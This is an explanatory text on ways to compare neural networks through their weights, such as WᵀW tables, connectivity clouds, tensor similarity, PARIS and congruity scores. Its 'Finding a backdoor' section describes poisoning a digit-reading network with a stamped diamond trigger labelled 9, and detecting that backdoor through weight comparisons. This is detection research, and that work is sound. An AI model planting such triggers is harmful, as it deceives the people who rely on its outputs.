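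Other ways of splitting or rescaling a unit change the table. The last column here gives the cosine similarity between the original table and each new one:

| Change to the second unit | Diagonal of WᵀW | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies, with all weights multiplied by 0.71 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Two copies, with only the outgoing weights halved | (1, 2) | 0.95 |
| Incoming weights times 10, outgoing weights divided by 10 | (1, 100) | 0.71 |
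| Removed | (1, 0) | 0.71 |

The first three changes don't affect a ReLU network's output, yet the third scores about the same as deleting the unit. One remedy is to rescale each unit so that its incoming and outgoing weight vectors have the same length, which weight decay also encourages during training. This turns the second change into the first and undoes the third.

Two networks can also have the same WᵀW but compute different functions. A fan-in and its negative contribute the same products to WᵀW, so the absolute-difference network's WᵀW has the rows (2, −2) and (−2, 2). A single unit with the fan-in (1.41, −1.41) gives the same matrix, but with ReLU it responds only when the first input is larger.

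Random weights can also produce a misleadingly high score. If the weights are drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero, the expected similarity between two untrained networks with h hidden units and n inputs is about h/(h + n + 1). With 61 inputs, this is 0.05 for three hidden units, 0.29 for 25 and 0.94 for 1,000. A high score between wide networks therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for untrained ones.

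Training may still make these tables comparable. In a 2024 paper on feature learning, Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that a trained layer's WᵀW is roughly proportional to a table built from the slopes of the output with respect to the layer's inputs. Each entry in that table is the product of two slopes, averaged over the data. In the absolute-difference network, the slopes are (1, −1) or (−1, 1), so the table has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), exactly half of WᵀW. Since rescaling a unit can change WᵀW without changing the slopes, any general match must come from how training sets the weights. Such a match would give a reason to compare WᵀW between trained networks, but not between arbitrary ones.

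The inputs to a deeper layer are hidden units, so their order and scale vary between networks. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) therefore aligns the layers' inputs before comparing the covariances of their weights. When the weights average zero, the covariance is WᵀW divided by the number of units. It describes the units as samples from a common distribution, so individual units don't have to be matched between networks. Earlier work cited in the paper found that these covariances can be enough to generate new networks with similar performance.

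### Units as points in a cloud

WᵀW leaves out the outgoing weights. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, include them by treating each hidden unit as a point whose coordinates are its incoming and outgoing weights, so a layer becomes a cloud of points. The absolute-difference network has the points (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1), while the single unit with the same WᵀW is at (1.41, −1.41, 1).

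The clouds can reveal groups of hidden units that don't show in the activations. In one task, a cue indicates which of two signals, A or B, the network should report. If the outgoing weights start large, training changes mostly those weights and leaves the incoming ones near their random values. The hidden units then respond to random mixtures of the signals, and the groups appear in the cloud but not in the activations. Among the units that are active when the cue is for A, the weights from signal A correlate with the outgoing weights. The same holds for signal B among the units active when the cue is for B. If the outgoing weights start small, training changes both sets of weights, and the groups become visible in the activations too.

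Ostojic and Fusi conclude that the relation between incoming and outgoing weights is necessary for this task, whereas groups in the activations depend on the details of training. Comparing activations alone could therefore make two networks look more different than they are.

Their framework describes a single network's cloud and doesn't define a distance between two clouds. One possible distance is the smallest total movement needed to turn one cloud into the other, where each point of an N-unit layer counts for 1/N. For layers of equal width, this becomes a form of unit matching, and the lists of weights in *Latent States in Neural Networks* are points of this kind. For layers of different widths, a unit's 1/N can be split among several partners.

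Rescaling or splitting a unit would still change this distance. For a single hidden layer of ReLU units without biases, we can fix that by recording only the direction of each fan-in and its length times the unit's outgoing weights, adding up these products for units that share a direction. A unit with fan-in (1, −1) and an outgoing weight of 1 is then recorded as the direction (0.71, −0.71) with a total of 1.41. The total stays the same if we multiply the fan-in by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10, or if we replace the unit with two copies that each have half the outgoing weight. To apply this to deeper networks, we would again have to align the inputs to each layer.

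### Tensor similarity

The methods so far handle some symmetries and miss others. Bilinear layers allow an exact solution. Once averaging has made their tables of coefficients symmetric, two such layers have the same tables exactly when they compute the same function. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues treat the averaged tables A and B as long lists of numbers and compute the cosine of the angle between them:

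similarity = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

Here ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The result lies between −1 and 1, and is 1 exactly when one network's output is a fixed positive multiple of the other's on every input.

For example, suppose one network has a single bilinear unit with fan-ins (1, 0) and (0, 1) and an outgoing weight of 1, so it computes x₁x₂. A second network has two bilinear units. Both fan-ins of the first unit are (1, 1), both fan-ins of the second are (1, −1), and the outgoing weights are ¼ and −¼. This network computes ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², which also equals x₁x₂.

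Unit matching can't compare these networks, because they have different numbers of units and no unit in one has the same incoming weights as a unit in the other. But both have the same averaged table, with rows (0, ½) and (½, 0), so their tensor similarity is 1.

We don't have to write out the tables to compute the score. If a unit in one network has the fan-ins w and v and the outgoing weight a, and a unit in the other has w′, v′ and a′, the pair contributes

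aa′[(w · w′)(v · v′) + (w · v′)(v · w′)]

Adding this up over all pairs gives 2⟨A, B⟩. In the example, pairing the single unit with the first of the two units contributes ¼(1 + 1) = ½, and pairing it with the second contributes −¼(−1 − 1) = ½, for a total of 1. Comparing each network with itself also gives 1, so the similarity is 1/√(1 × 1) = 1.

For networks with several layers, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the results for one layer to compute those for the next, which takes only a few matrix products per layer. To limit the computation, they average the coefficients within each layer separately, so the guarantee no longer covers every pair of networks that compute the same function. For example, one network might compute x₁² and x₂² in its first layer and multiply them in its second, while another computes x₁x₂ and then squares it. Both output x₁²x₂², but this calculation gives them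 a similarity of 0. Someone who cares about intermediate steps may accept that result, since the networks compute the answer differently.

The researchers also derive a version that weights the coefficients so that ⟨A, B⟩ equals the average product of the two outputs over random inputs drawn from a bell curve. A formula gives this average exactly, without generating any inputs. Every direction counts equally, including those in which real data barely vary. This is useful for finding backdoors, but less useful for judging whether two networks learned the same task in the same way. Two bilinear colour networks could agree on every Munsell card and still get a low score because of differences left in their weights from the random start.

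### Finding a backdoor

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested their score on a network that reads digits in photographs of house numbers. Partway through training, they stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the images and labelled those images as 9. The network learned to answer 9 for 96% of stamped images, and it still classified 81% of clean test images correctly.

They then compared saved versions of the network from before and after the attack. For each measure, they took the average similarity between versions from the same period and subtracted the average similarity between versions from different periods. A larger difference means the measure separates the two periods more clearly.

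| What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| Behaviour on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity for the whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Behaviour on stamped images | 0.62 |

The last row has the largest gap, but only someone who already knows the trigger could run that comparison. Tensor similarity detected the change without any stamped images and located it in the right digit. This test favoured raw weights because all the versions came from one training run, which kept their units in roughly the same order.

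An inspector would need a clean version of the same network to make this comparison. A large change in the output for 9 does not by itself indicate an attack, because teaching a network a new digit can also cause one. In a related experiment, the researchers removed the digit 9 from the training images for a while, and the score for that output then grouped the network with earlier versions that had never seen a 9.

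The score also showed that a network learning modular addition kept reorganising after it reached perfect accuracy on new examples. The frequencies the network used settled only near the end of training. In a two-layer language model with about 2.9 million parameters, tensor similarity distinguished several stages of training that other measures did not clearly separate.

Tensor similarity's main limitation is that it works only for multilinear models, which are built entirely from multiplication and addition. This excludes most current networks because they use ReLU or softmax attention. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues think this trade-off is fundamental, because ordinary networks do not seem to allow a score that meets all three of their requirements and is feasible to compute.

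### Learning to predict similarity

For ordinary networks, an approximate score may have to be enough. In *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026) trained a network to take the weights of two other networks as input and predict how similar their activations would be. This work belongs to a field that Han and colleagues call weight space learning, which uses trained networks as data. By their account, early methods in the field processed the weights directly, while later ones account for the arbitrary order of units.

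Lin and colleagues' method, PARIS, represents everything that leads up to a chosen layer as a graph. Units are nodes and weights are labels on the connections, so reordering the units only relabels the nodes. For attention, PARIS uses the query-key and value-output products, which avoids the arbitrary choice of basis. One version summarises each layer separately and compares the summaries. A slower version processes both layers together.

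Lin and colleagues trained 2,000 ResNets and 1,350 vision transformers, which process images as a series of patches. They used half of these networks to train PARIS, a quarter to validate it, and the rest to test it. To get the right answers, they ran the networks on 1,000 images, which PARIS never receives, and computed five measures of similarity between the networks' activations.

In a smaller test with 50 ResNets, they compared its predictions with a plain cosine between corresponding weights. The table gives each method's correlation with the measured similarities:

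| Activation measure | Cosine of weights | PARIS, separate | PARIS, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, linear version | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| CKA, second version | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Agreement of linear predictions | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Disagreement of simple classifiers | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

PARIS clearly extracts information from the weights that the cosine misses, but some of these correlations are too low to trust for a single pair of layers. Lin and colleagues also compared PARIS with tensor similarity on 300 networks that had only linear layers. Tensor similarity had a correlation of 0.94 with linear CKA, which is impressive for a formula that needed no training examples. The two versions of PARIS reached 0.95 and 0.97. For disagreement between simple classifiers, the correlations were 0.52 for tensor similarity and 0.63 and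 0.67 for the two versions of PARIS.

Lin and colleagues tested PARIS on unfamiliar designs by training it on narrower networks and testing it on wider ones. Both versions of PARIS beat the other learned methods. A single PARIS network trained on both ResNets and vision transformers also worked on new members of each family, with some loss of accuracy. Those tests evaluated each family separately, so they don't show how well PARIS compares a ResNet with a vision transformer. Lin and colleagues also compared image encoders with text encoders in models trained on paired pictures and captions, and found this harder than comparing encoders of the same kind.

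PARIS's predictions were also useful for a task it had not been trained on. Researchers can connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a small trained adapter, but some connections work much better than others. Lin and colleagues used PARIS to pick five of 20 possible connections and trained adapters only for those. The best of the five lost less accuracy than the best of the five picked by any other method they tested.

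Training PARIS took five to eight GPU hours, plus about 658 to train the networks it learned from. For 200 layers, the separate version takes about 177 seconds to prepare its summaries, compared with 74 seconds to collect and prepare activations. Each comparison then takes 1.1 milliseconds with summaries and 40.5 with activations, so the separate version is faster overall after about 2,600 comparisons. The joint version takes 265 milliseconds per pair, which is slower than measuring activations directly.

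PARIS needs no inputs to compare networks, but it learned from similarities measured on particular images. If two networks behave alike on those images but differently on stamped ones, even a perfect prediction of the measured similarity would miss the difference. The score may also change when someone rescales ReLU units, although PARIS's correlations stayed fairly stable when Lin and colleagues tried this.

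### Comparing interpretations

If two networks follow the same algorithm, it may not matter how similar their weights are. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two networks follow the same algorithm without having to describe it. Under its definition, two interpretations are equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other.

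Nobody can list all the networks that carry out an algorithm, so researchers sample some. They alter parts of a network that don't affect how it does the task, which gives a variant that should have the same interpretation. They then check whether the network's activations are closer to those of its variant or to those of the other network being compared. Closeness here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other.

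Each round makes this check once from each network's side. If a network was at least as close to its own variant in s of the 2n checks from n rounds, the score, which they call congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

For example, if 11 of 20 checks favour the network's own variant, then s/n is 1.1 and the congruity is 0.9, so the two networks are hard to tell apart. If all 20 do, the congruity is 0.

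Sun and Toneva first tested the congruity score on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, built a transformer for each and generated 100 variants of every transformer. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm and lower between networks with different ones. The four algorithms that began by sorting the list had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the two that counted numbers.

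Sun and Toneva also tested language models on the kind of sentence about Mary and John that Cao and colleagues used. Earlier researchers had found that the GPT-2 family of models uses one circuit to complete such sentences and the Pythia family uses another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, even though the models ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not fully explain why.

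If the score is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. But to make the variants, they must already know which parts of the network matter for the task. For the language models, Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that other researchers had found. The score also depends on the sentences Sun and Toneva chose.

They prove a lower bound on the difference between two interpretations. If d is the distance between the networks' activations, the difference is at least

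(d − e) / (L + 1)

where e allows for differences in the networks' outputs and for imperfect descriptions of their activations, and L measures how strongly a small change in a circuit can affect those activations. With d = 0.5, e = 0.1 and L = 3, the interpretations differ by at least 0.1. Similar activations are weaker evidence that two interpretations match, because a vague interpretation covers many different networks. "It gives the right answer somehow" fits any accurate network.

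The result therefore depends on how detailed the interpretation is. The clock and pizza networks could count as equivalent if it describes them only as combining several circles, and as different if it also specifies how they combine the two numbers on each circle.

### The methods side by side

No method meets all four requirements for ordinary networks:

| Method | Unaffected by weight symmetries | Works across widths and designs | Needs no chosen inputs | Cost |
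|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | Reordering, but not rescaling of single units | Yes, with care between designs | No | Low |
| Unit matching | Reordering, and rescaling if normalised first | No | Yes, when matching by weights | Seconds to minutes |
| WᵀW | Reordering, and rescaling if balanced first | Different widths with the same inputs | Yes | Low |
| Connectivity clouds | Reordering, and rescaling if adjusted for | Different widths with the same inputs and outputs | Yes | Depends on the distance chosen |
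| Tensor similarity | Yes for one layer, not always for several | Different widths, multilinear models only | Yes | A few matrix products per layer |
| PARIS | Reordering and attention bases, but no guarantee for rescaling | Different widths and depths, similar to those in training | Only during its training | High at first, then low for the separate version |
| Congruity | Mostly | Yes | No | Requires a known circuit |
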